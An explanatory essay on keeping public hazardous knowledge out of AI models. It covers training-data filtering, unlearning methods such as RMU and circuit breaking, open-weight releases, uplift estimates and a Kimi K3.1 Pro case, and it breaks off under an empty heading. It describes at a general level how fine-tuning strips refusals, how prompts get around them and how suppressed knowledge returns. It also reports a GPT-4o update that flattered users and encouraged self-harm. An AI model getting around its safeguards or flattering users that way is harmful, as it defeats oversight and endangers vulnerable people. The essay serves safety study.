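# Withholding Public Knowledge from AI Models: Legal and Ethical Limits

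## Public facts, hazardous facts and what a model learns from them

Companies that build large AI models choose the text those models learn from, and some leave out material that could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Much of this material is available to anyone in textbooks, journals and websites. Omission means leaving such information out of what a model learns, or removing it afterwards, so that the model does not know it. Unlike most other safeguards, it applies to facts that everyone is legally free to read. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

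### How a model learns

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a large network acts on the others. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training software then feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make the sum of −log p<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>) small over all the text, where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t. Each term in the sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that appeared.

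Suppose many training texts mention Canberra as the capital of Australia. A model is penalized less during training if it gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is", so training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. No single weight stores the fact. Saying that a model "knows" the fact is shorthand for saying that it reliably produces the fact when asked.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs over trillions of tokens. A shorter stage, post-training, uses selected examples and rewards to shape how the model answers, including which requests it declines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove later.

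The philosopher Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, explains that the system has learned from the data but does not hold the data, so there is no file to erase. That is slightly too strong, since models can repeat some training passages word for word, and Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, mentions guardrails that developers use to prevent this. But Floridi's point holds for facts. Liu's example is the sentence "Biden is the US president", true when he wrote, which appears in news articles, books and casual messages, so deleting one article barely affects what a model learns. Liu also expects some facts to be easier to remove than others. He thinks a car accident in Palo Alto would be easier to remove than the name of a president, which would be easier than the fact that the sun rises every day, because so much other knowledge depends on that last fact. If he is right, a developer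 may manage to remove an obscure laboratory protocol but not the general chemistry behind it.

A chatbot usually also has filters around its model, and often gives the model access to the web. Omitting a fact from the training data limits only what the model can supply by itself, and the model may still read that fact on a web page during a conversation.

### Open and closed weights

A developer's options for dealing with a dangerous answer after release depend on who holds the weights. A closed model stays on computers the developer controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can screen requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced an update of its GPT-4o model with the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

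An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. This has large benefits, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and open weights let people without that money study one or adapt it, for instance to a minority language. Releasing the weights also ends the developer's control over the model. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot revert those copies. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops casual users, but existing copies keep circulating. A corrected version helps only if the people who built on the old one adopt it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out about accident risks.

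Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. They can run the model without the filter that came with it, and they can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) to remove the refusals instilled in post-training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Omission appeals to developers who publish weights because removing a model's refusals exposes facts it learned but can't expose facts it never learned. However, anyone who has the missing documents can undo the omission by training the model on them. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make the process laborious. When the facts are public, the documents are by definition obtainable. But someone who has collected them all already has the facts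 the developer left out, though perhaps not the help in understanding them.

### Two meanings of "public domain"

"Public domain" means different things in copyright law and export law. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that a work is in the public domain if its copyright has ended or if it never met the requirements for protection. The US rules on arms exports, which Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces, instead apply the term to information that is published and generally accessible, for example through bookstores, patent offices, open conferences or libraries that admit the public. The parallel rules for commercial and dual-use goods call such information "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information available by subscription counts if anyone who wants the subscription can buy it.

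A work can be public in one sense and not the other. The Center for the Study of the Public Domain's *Public Domain Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Dickens, whose novels are out of copyright but still sold in shops. Many copyrighted works are free to read online, though nobody may sell or translate them without permission. Copyright never covers facts, formulae or scientific principles, even when the book that states them is protected, so the copyright in a new chemistry textbook covers its wording but not the reactions it describes.

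Copyright and hazard are separate problems for an AI developer. A publisher who objects to training wants its own text removed, even if the model learns the same facts from another book. A developer worried about a hazardous fact has to find every text that conveys it, regardless of who owns the copyright or whether it has expired. Only public access matters when a developer omits material because it is dangerous, so "public knowledge" here means information that anyone may lawfully obtain from published sources. This includes material that is tedious to get, such as an old conference paper in a distant library, but excludes leaked and stolen files.

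### A lesson from locks

Information is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The Victorians argued publicly about a fairly harmless example, the weaknesses of locks. Around the Great Exhibition of 1851, the locksmith A. C. Hobbs showed he could open some of the most trusted locks in England, including one by the firm of Bramah that took him sixteen days. Many people thought nobody should discuss such weaknesses in print. Hobbs and Dodd disagreed in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, an 1853 handbook. They wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more about picking locks than any book could teach them. They argued that not knowing would hurt the owners of bad locks, and that open discussion would push inventors to make better ones. They drew a comparison with press reports on adulterated milk, which had alarmed timid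 readers without teaching milkmen anything about the practice.

Knowledge of a lock's weak point is dual-use. Hazardous knowledge is a narrower class, covering only true information that could materially help someone cause serious harm, and theft from a cupboard would rarely count. AI developers worry about weapons that could kill large numbers of people and about attacks on computer systems. In those areas, the Victorian argument returns almost unchanged, as the claim that a model reveals nothing new when it repeats what is already in print.

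The "rogues already know" argument was sound for locks because the likely wrongdoers were professionals and because a householder who learned of a defect could buy a better lock. Neither condition necessarily holds for AI models. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 feared what novices might do, and a clear handbook can teach a novice. People also can't always replace the thing at risk. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of hearing about it, but developing a vaccine takes much longer. Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available sources add, and the "rogues already know" argument amounts to claiming that uplift is close to zero.

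### Secrecy, omission and refusal

People use "withholding" for at least three acts, which differ mainly in where the fact still exists afterwards.

| Act | What happens | Where the fact remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Someone keeps information from the world | With its holders |
| Omission | Someone keeps information out of a model | In libraries, online and perhaps in other models |
| Refusal | A model declines to state something it knows | In libraries and also in the model's weights |

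Governments sometimes try to suppress material pieced together from open sources, as the United States did in 1979 when it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Withholding published material from an AI model, by contrast, still leaves it available for people to read.

Floridi's distinction between deleting and blocking information is useful here, although he developed it for privacy and copyright and expressly set security aside. Deletion makes information unavailable, while blocking leaves it in existence but makes it inaccessible to some people in some circumstances. An example of deletion is the British data regulator requiring Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete the data it held after the scandal of 2018. In the Google Spain case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice required a form of blocking when it made Google drop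 information about a man's financial history from its search results. The information stayed online, and anyone could still reach it from another region or through a virtual private network. Blocking takes little effort and is flexible and easy to reverse, but it doesn't stop anyone who is determined.

A chatbot's refusal to answer is also a form of blocking. Floridi says, in language he calls very anthropomorphic, that the chatbot "knows" the answer but "refuses" to give it, and a cunning prompt may get it out. For private data, he thinks it would be better if the chatbot did not know the answer at all.

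Omitting a fact from training data has the same effect on the model as deleting it. For the public, the effect is much closer to the delisting in Google Spain, because the fact stays available and only one route to it closes. Some of the disagreement over omission arises because one side considers the effect on the model and calls it erasure, while the other considers the public's remaining access and calls it trivial.

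Omission and refusal can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially when a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. This is usually called unlearning, a term that covers very different things. In the strict sense that *Position* (2026) defends, a developer names a set F of documents within the training data D and succeeds if the model ends up like one trained afresh on D without F. In the loose sense, the developer only wants the model to stop producing certain content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removal from suppression and warns against treating them as interchangeable. Even strict unlearning can fail to remove a public fact, because the fact will survive if it also appears in documents outside F. At the loosest end, Liu describes instructing a capable model to pretend ignorance. This works best on things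 the model knows well, so it is a form of refusal.

The difference between refusal and omission also matters to the user. A user who is refused knows there is something to look for and can look elsewhere. Liu points out that nobody can say in general how a model will behave on matters it has not learned. It might answer at random or be confidently wrong, so the user may have no idea that anything is missing.

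### Who withholds, and who may object

Developers are the most obvious people to withhold knowledge from a model, but others can do it earlier or from outside the company. Data owners can bar web crawlers from their sites or decline to license an archive. Funders can attach conditions to research, including limits on publication. Under US arms-export rules, university work stops counting as fundamental research once the researchers accept certain limits of this kind. States can order companies to restrict a model. When Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to suspend its processing of Italian users' personal data, OpenAI temporarily closed ChatGPT to Italy. This blocked access without changing the model's weights, but Floridi can imagine a European court one day ordering a company to make its chatbot unlearn something. He also recognizes that an autocrat could abuse unlearning.

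Withholding public knowledge from a model may give several parties a complaint. Researchers whose papers are omitted lose a channel to readers, and readers lose an answer. A developer ordered to omit material has to ship a less knowledgeable product, as does everyone who builds on it. People described in the omitted texts may also object. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited filters meant to remove undesirable content and found that they disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans, while frequently missing private information and explicit hate speech. The filters' decisions tracked lists of forbidden words. These filters were not designed to find weapons information, but a list of pathogen names could just as easily flag a history of an epidemic or a report of a vaccine trial. On some views the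 model itself might have a complaint, if an AI system can have interests and an accurate picture of the world is among them. Whether any present system has interests is disputed.

### Pointless or costly?

Leaving a fact out of a model seems pointless if the fact is printed in a book in every large library, because a person who wants it for harm can find it there. But the omission could be a serious loss if people come to rely on models for information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in daily life, and the technology is already changing how people get information. If most of these users come to learn mainly through models, a fact that the models lack will be effectively unavailable to most people, even if libraries still have it.

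These objections are hard to reconcile, because the first assumes that the library is a good substitute for the model and the second assumes that it is a poor one. If it is a poor substitute, omitting facts from the model hinders attackers as well as curious students, and if it is a good one, the students lose little.

A critic can still hold both objections by applying them to different readers. A determined attacker may spend a week searching a library, while a student with a passing question will not, so omission mostly affects harmless people. But the attacker may instead be an amateur who needs a patient explanation of how scattered facts fit together, while the honest specialists who use those facts already own the books. Which case is closer to the truth can differ from fact to fact, and it can change as other models appear, since every developer can say that its model adds little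 to the previous release. The same report warns that these small additions can accumulate into a large one.

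## How facts are kept out of a model, and what else is lost

Honest users lose less when a developer can remove a hazardous fact without also removing related knowledge. Developers can filter the text before training, or train on everything and try to remove the hazardous material later. The companies that filter rarely describe how they do it. OpenAI states that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models. But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, told Fortune (2025) that the big labs "don't really tell you anything" about such work, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risk.

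Biderman, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in public. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on a filtered version of it, and compared the models' knowledge. The ICLR machine-learning conference published the work in 2026.

### From word list to trained model

To define what to leave out, the team used a stand-in for real weapons instructions. This was the biology part of WMDP, a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless by itself, such as which viral vectors carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The questions come with 24,453 scientific papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

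Filtering began with a word list. A language model processed 15,231 of the threat-related papers and picked out technical terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text, and the team kept 6,178 of those terms. A simple program then searched about 410 million web documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. This step took little computing power, and nearly 92% of the documents passed without needing further checks.

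The second step was a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labeled documents to estimate the probability that a text contains the unwanted knowledge. The team ran it only on the flagged documents and removed those with a probability above 0.0105, so little more than a 1% chance was enough to exclude a document.

Pretraining had two stages, a long one on 500 billion tokens of web text and a shorter one, which developers often call mid-training, on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in mid-training. The "weak" filter did the same in the first stage but used the classifier in mid-training, where it dropped 4.96%. The team made up the lost volume with repeated or substitute text, so every model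 was trained on 550 billion tokens. All the models also had 6.9 billion parameters, so any large difference in their knowledge should come from the choice of text.

The filtering took little computation compared with training. The team estimated the arithmetic operations in one training run as C = 8.32 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (6.86 billion) and D the number of tokens (550 billion). That gives about 3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The most computationally intensive version of the filter, which used the classifier in both parts, took 2.62 × 10<sup>20</sup>, or 0.83% as many. The cost of training puts such experiments out of reach for most academics. The computing contract for the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

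### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice tests overstate what language models know, because a model can often guess the right option from its style. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly when shown only the answer options. It also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most likely one as the model's choice.

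| Training text | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

On the cloze version, the strong filter brought the model's score down to chance and the weak filter nearly did. But on the multiple-choice version, the weakly filtered model still scored 9 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Some of those 9 points may come from skill at taking tests, and some from real knowledge that the filter missed or that the model pieced together from ordinary biology.

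The general scores hardly changed, apart from a loss of 1.7 points on MMLU under the strong filter. The weakly filtered model's average score improved, mostly because it did better at predicting the last word of a passage. But the models were small, and the team stopped training them once the unfiltered one answered about half of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly. The experiment can't rule out that a much larger model would infer more of the missing material from what remains.

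### What went out with the hazardous text

The filters made many mistakes. On a labeled test collection, the word list caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. More than a third of that collection was threat-related. The proportion is far lower on the open web, so false alarms must make up a far larger share of the documents flagged there.

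When the team raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, so that only documents rated more likely hazardous than not were removed, the filter dropped 0.94% of pretraining documents instead of the 8.42% that the word list had flagged. By a rough estimate from these figures, the classifier would rate about eight in nine of the documents removed from the long training run, or roughly 30 million, as probably harmless.

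Samples of what the weak filter removed in mid-training show the kinds of errors it made. It removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short in 2020, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about how to disguise compiled code. Discussion of COVID-19 was a common cause of these errors. The filter also removed biology that patients and doctors would want a model to know, including a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics.

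Such losses can be real even though they barely show up in the general scores. The scores held up partly because a model can learn about lung transplants from many other documents. But MMLU also has few questions about transplant rejection, and an average over 57 subjects can hide a drop in one. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that they saw no net loss outside biology, and they warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss. They deliberately erred toward removing too much and expect better classifiers to make fewer errors.

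Filtering smaller units of text may help too, since a long article can be harmless except for one paragraph. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for the unwanted subject. Token filtering was better than document filtering at removing the target while sparing related fields. For a model of 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would have. The experiment also shows that a developer could use the same tool to remove a wholly benign field.

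### Putting the facts back

Filtering is attractive mainly because its effects survive some tampering. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training its finished models further on the threat-related papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. All the models improved on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered one. In earlier studies, safeguards that developers had added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps.

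It is unclear whether this would stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much, since a person who can manage a hundred can usually manage thousands. They think good data will be harder to get, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Part of that sum paid for writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. On the other hand, recognizing the papers relevant to a real weapon may take more expertise than recognizing those relevant to a harmless stand-in. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same experiments, EleutherAI says it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but hopes it will hold back people who have little.

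Filtering was far less effective at stopping models from using facts supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers and asked the models each one twice, once with the abstract in the prompt and once without. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some abuse to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering has this effect on tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because they require no precise knowledge. A laboratory technique does require precise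 knowledge, which only a small part of the training text contains.

The team also tried filling the gap with falsehoods. It used a language model to rewrite the threat-related papers so that they were wrong, then mixed the results into the mid-training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the models' WMDP-Bio scores often rose. The team speculates that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. The failure is perhaps welcome for the sake of honesty, because a model trained on planted errors would mislead a medical student as readily as an attacker.

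### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic filtered for a wider range of weapons and got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested several ways of finding it, from matching a list of names to having a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classify text using written rules. Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of hazardous texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are hazardous, and 1 is perfect.) Running Sonnet over the whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a far smaller model, trained on labeled examples, that scored 0.94.

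The team also tried using Sonnet to recheck what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Sonnet had excelled. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy therefore hasn't shown that the filter works.

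With the small classifier alone, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions had four options, so the team measured the share of above-chance performance that remained:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance. At that setting, tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. A more aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. The team left retraining attacks to future work. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

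### Unlearning

A filter has to run before training, so a developer that discovers a missed topic afterwards must pay to train a new model or try unlearning. RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024 along with the WMDP test, is a typical unlearning method.

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, an activation, and passes it to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and adjusts weights so that its activations become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on everything else. Call the hazardous documents the forget set F and a sample of harmless ones the retain set R. Let h<sub>θ</sub>(x) be the activation that the changing model produces for a token x in its context, and h<sub>0</sub>(x) the activation in an untouched copy. Training then makes this quantity small:

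L(θ) = mean over F of ‖h<sub>θ</sub>(x) − c·u‖² + α · mean over R of ‖h<sub>θ</sub>(x) − h<sub>0</sub>(x)‖²

Here u is a randomly chosen direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the size of the target activation c·u. The first term is small when every hazardous token produces this same meaningless activation, which gives the later layers no usable information. The second term is small when harmless text produces the same activations as it did before unlearning, and α sets the weight of this term relative to the first.

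The weak point is the boundary between the forget set (F) and the retain set (R). Training also pushes the model toward noise on benign subjects that resemble F and are poorly represented in R. Li, Pan and colleagues reported such damage from their own method, RMU. It brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance and barely changed overall MMLU scores, but the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which nurses and system administrators need.

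The other problem is that the suppression may not last. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, a later method with the same two-part design. It preserves activations on harmless text and turns those on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering, and rather better on multiple-choice questions. After further training, even on harmless text with no biology in it, the suppressed knowledge came back, which did not happen in the filtered models. This fits a 2023 finding, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Chen and colleagues say they chose filtering because of the same two weaknesses, recoverable knowledge and damage to useful abilities.

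The one advantage of circuit breaking was that, combined with filtering, it kept the models from answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. No combination of defenses worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text.

### Does unlearning do what the law wants?

What a developer can promise depends on whether it removes data from a model or suppresses the model's outputs. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the two methods in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and argue that people in law and policy expect more of unlearning than it can deliver. A developer with a legal duty to delete data can't meet it by suppressing outputs. Removing the data may not stop the output either, because a model can generalize from what is left. Neither method controls what people do with the answers, and someone can put even an innocent answer to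 a harmful use.

RMU is suppression by this account. It also fails the strict standard that *Position* defends, under which an unlearned model should match one trained from scratch without the forget set. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to this, and they can answer questions about a hazardous paper when given one. A model after RMU or circuit breaking is supposed to break down when given the same paper, so a method can fail as unlearning because it prevents more than leaving out the data would.

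The strict standard makes sense for privacy, because a person who demands erasure has a claim about particular records. It suits public hazardous facts less well. Nobody has a right to have a published virology paper deleted from a model, and the developer wants the model to be unable to help, wherever it learned the information. A developer that says its model has "unlearned" a weapon could truthfully mean that certain documents are gone, that the model fails a certain test, or only that it breaks down when the subject comes up, so a regulator would need to ask which is meant.

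### Hacking skill and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried omitting data when training a leading open-weight model. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement learning environments, where a model attempts tasks and training rewards success, but kept general coding. The company said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

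The data seems to have been removed after pretraining, though "training corpus" might suggest otherwise. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of its predecessor, Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter account of the announcement, places the removed data in mid-training and reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro therefore most likely inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining and only lacked some of the later training data. *Deep Ignorance* filtered data from the start of training, so its results on tampering don't carry over to K3.1 Pro.

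Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which the model must turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. A build trained with the security data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had scored 33%. By these figures, further training would have added 57.5 points, and leaving out the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

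The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new networks as an Anthropic model from June 2026, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Kimi K3 had been well behind. In an earlier British and American evaluation published by the US standards agency NIST, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, while the best US models completed 28.5.

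Timing is one possible reason that removing the data achieved so little. Another is that attacking software is mostly a skill, which a model can build from programming knowledge that Moonshot had every reason to keep. Maier notes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability came from broad coding data. The test also supplied the program's source code and a hint, so the prompt contained much of what the model needed. Finding a flaw in code the model can read is easier than working out a missing fact about a virus from first principles.

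The 9.5 points may also have come with a loss of defensive skill. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organizations inspect old software that nobody else checks, and finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit. A test made up of attacks doesn't measure how much defensive skill was lost when the data was removed.

### Keeping the knowledge and guarding it

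Leaving knowledge out of a model denies it to everyone who relies on the model's own memory. A developer that keeps its weights private can instead include the knowledge and control who can access it.

Having the model refuse to answer is the simplest way to withhold facts, but users have often found prompts that get around refusals. Developers therefore add classifiers that block hazardous requests and answers. Anthropic built one for nuclear questions with the US government. O'Brien and colleagues think such classifiers can make attacks on closed models much less successful but are unlikely to stop all of them. Classifiers, like training filters, mistake some harmless text for hazardous text, but developers can correct those mistakes without training a new model. Developers of biology models also have to choose between these methods, and some have left viral data out of the training data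 for models that learn from genetic sequences.

Vetted access goes further and restricts the model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model had made a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Defenders have had trouble fixing flaws as fast as they are reported. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) relayed a critic's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers.

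A developer can also leave facts out of a model's training data and let only vetted users reach them through the model. EleutherAI suggests training a model on filtered text and connecting it to a separate database of the missing documents for trusted users. This works because the model can use facts supplied in its prompt, an ability that is a weakness in an open-weight model. A virologist with a recognized employer could then consult the withheld papers through the model, while a student without one would have to read them in the library.

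## Whether leaving out public facts makes harm less likely

The simplest objection to omission is that removing a fact from a model doesn't prevent harm if the fact is already public. The US government paid for a test of a similar claim after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Federal agencies had restricted access to maps, aerial images and other location data because they feared that terrorists would use them to attack important sites, but they had trouble separating the sensitive data from the rest. Two agencies asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, for a method of doing this, which RAND summarizes in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*.

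RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) examined whether each federal source would be useful to an attacker and whether the attacker could get similar information elsewhere. RAND reviewed more than 2,000 web pages and found over 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and foreign suppliers, that offered similar data. Moulton (2004), in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, took this as proof that the removals had been unnecessary, which goes a little further than RAND's conclusion of "little unique use".

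Almost no omission from an AI model would pass RAND's second question, since public knowledge is by definition available elsewhere. But that question suits a map better than a model. Someone who wants the route of a pipeline needs to look up only one thing, and any of several sources will do. Growing a virus takes many facts in the right order, and advice when something goes wrong. A library may have all the facts and still not give that help, so the better question for a model is whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

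### A formula for the harm avoided

A simple model separates the things that matter:

harm avoided = N × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) × L × s

N is the number of people who would seriously attempt an attack in some period. p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that one of them succeeds with a model that knows the facts, and p<sub>0</sub> is the chance without that model, using everything else available. L is the average loss from a successful attack, and s is the share of attackers who cannot switch to another model that knows the same facts.

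Take some invented numbers. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack over a decade, the model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 2%, a success kills 1,000 people, and 60% of the attackers cannot switch. Then

100 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 deaths avoided.

The expected number of successful attacks falls from 2 to 1.4. Nobody could detect that change in a decade of records, so anyone arguing for omission has to rely on estimates of the separate terms.

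The "already public" argument amounts to the claim that the uplift, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>, is about zero. Uplift could also be negative if a model gives bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

A developer that filters its training data still releases a model, and that model can explain laboratory equipment or find gaps in a plan. In the formula, p<sub>0</sub> should therefore be the chance of success with the filtered model, which is probably higher than the chance with no model at all. A trial that compares people who have a model with people who have none will tend to overstate the benefit of omission somewhat.

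### When a rival model knows the same facts

If another company publishes an equally helpful open-weight model that knows the facts, most attackers can download it. Then s might fall from 0.6 to 0.05, and the same omission would avoid 50 deaths instead of 600. Even if no such model exists yet, attackers may only have to wait for one. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at roughly three months.

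The quality of the rival model makes a large difference. If it raised the chance of success only to 1.5%, the 95 attackers who switched would each have a chance of success half a percentage point lower, which would avoid 475 deaths. The five who could not switch would account for another 50, bringing the total to 525, close to the original 600. So a developer has to show that the other model helps about as much, not just that it contains the same facts.

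Developers rarely check whether leaving out public facts makes harm less likely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such alternatives. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one attempt. Reflection gave a small group of novices five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using only its open-weight model Beam or only the rival Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and the sample included a marked outlier.

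Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help. Its trial cannot establish this, because it compares the two models without a group working from ordinary sources. The trial can address whether people could get the same help by switching models. If a larger trial showed that Kimi K3 helps at least as much as Beam, removing facts from Beam would stop very few people.

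The rival's decision also affects how much the first company's omission achieves. If both companies leave the facts out, s goes back to 0.6 and together they prevent 600 deaths, although either omission alone would have prevented only about 50. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own omission makes little difference, even when a joint omission would make a large one.

### What a model can add to a library

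A novice who relies on a library has to find the right documents among many irrelevant ones, choose between conflicting methods, and combine steps that different papers describe for different purposes. A model trained only on public information can help with all of this. When an experiment fails, it can also suggest a cause from a photograph of the failed cells, which a paper can't do.

A lack of hands-on skill, materials or money limits how much a model's help can contribute to harm. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young physicists designed a nuclear weapon from open sources, but they had no plutonium. A model can't supply materials, and if it only helps people finish a plan they can't carry out, it adds almost nothing to their ability to cause harm, whatever information it contains.

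Researchers have tried to measure uplift by giving some people a model and others only the internet, and the first trials found little. In a RAND trial published in 2024, 15 small teams planned biological attacks, and the plans from teams with a model were not significantly more viable than the others. An OpenAI trial from the same year tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found that access to a model produced small gains that were not statistically significant. Both trials used models from 2023, which are now outdated.

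### Trials with questions and plans

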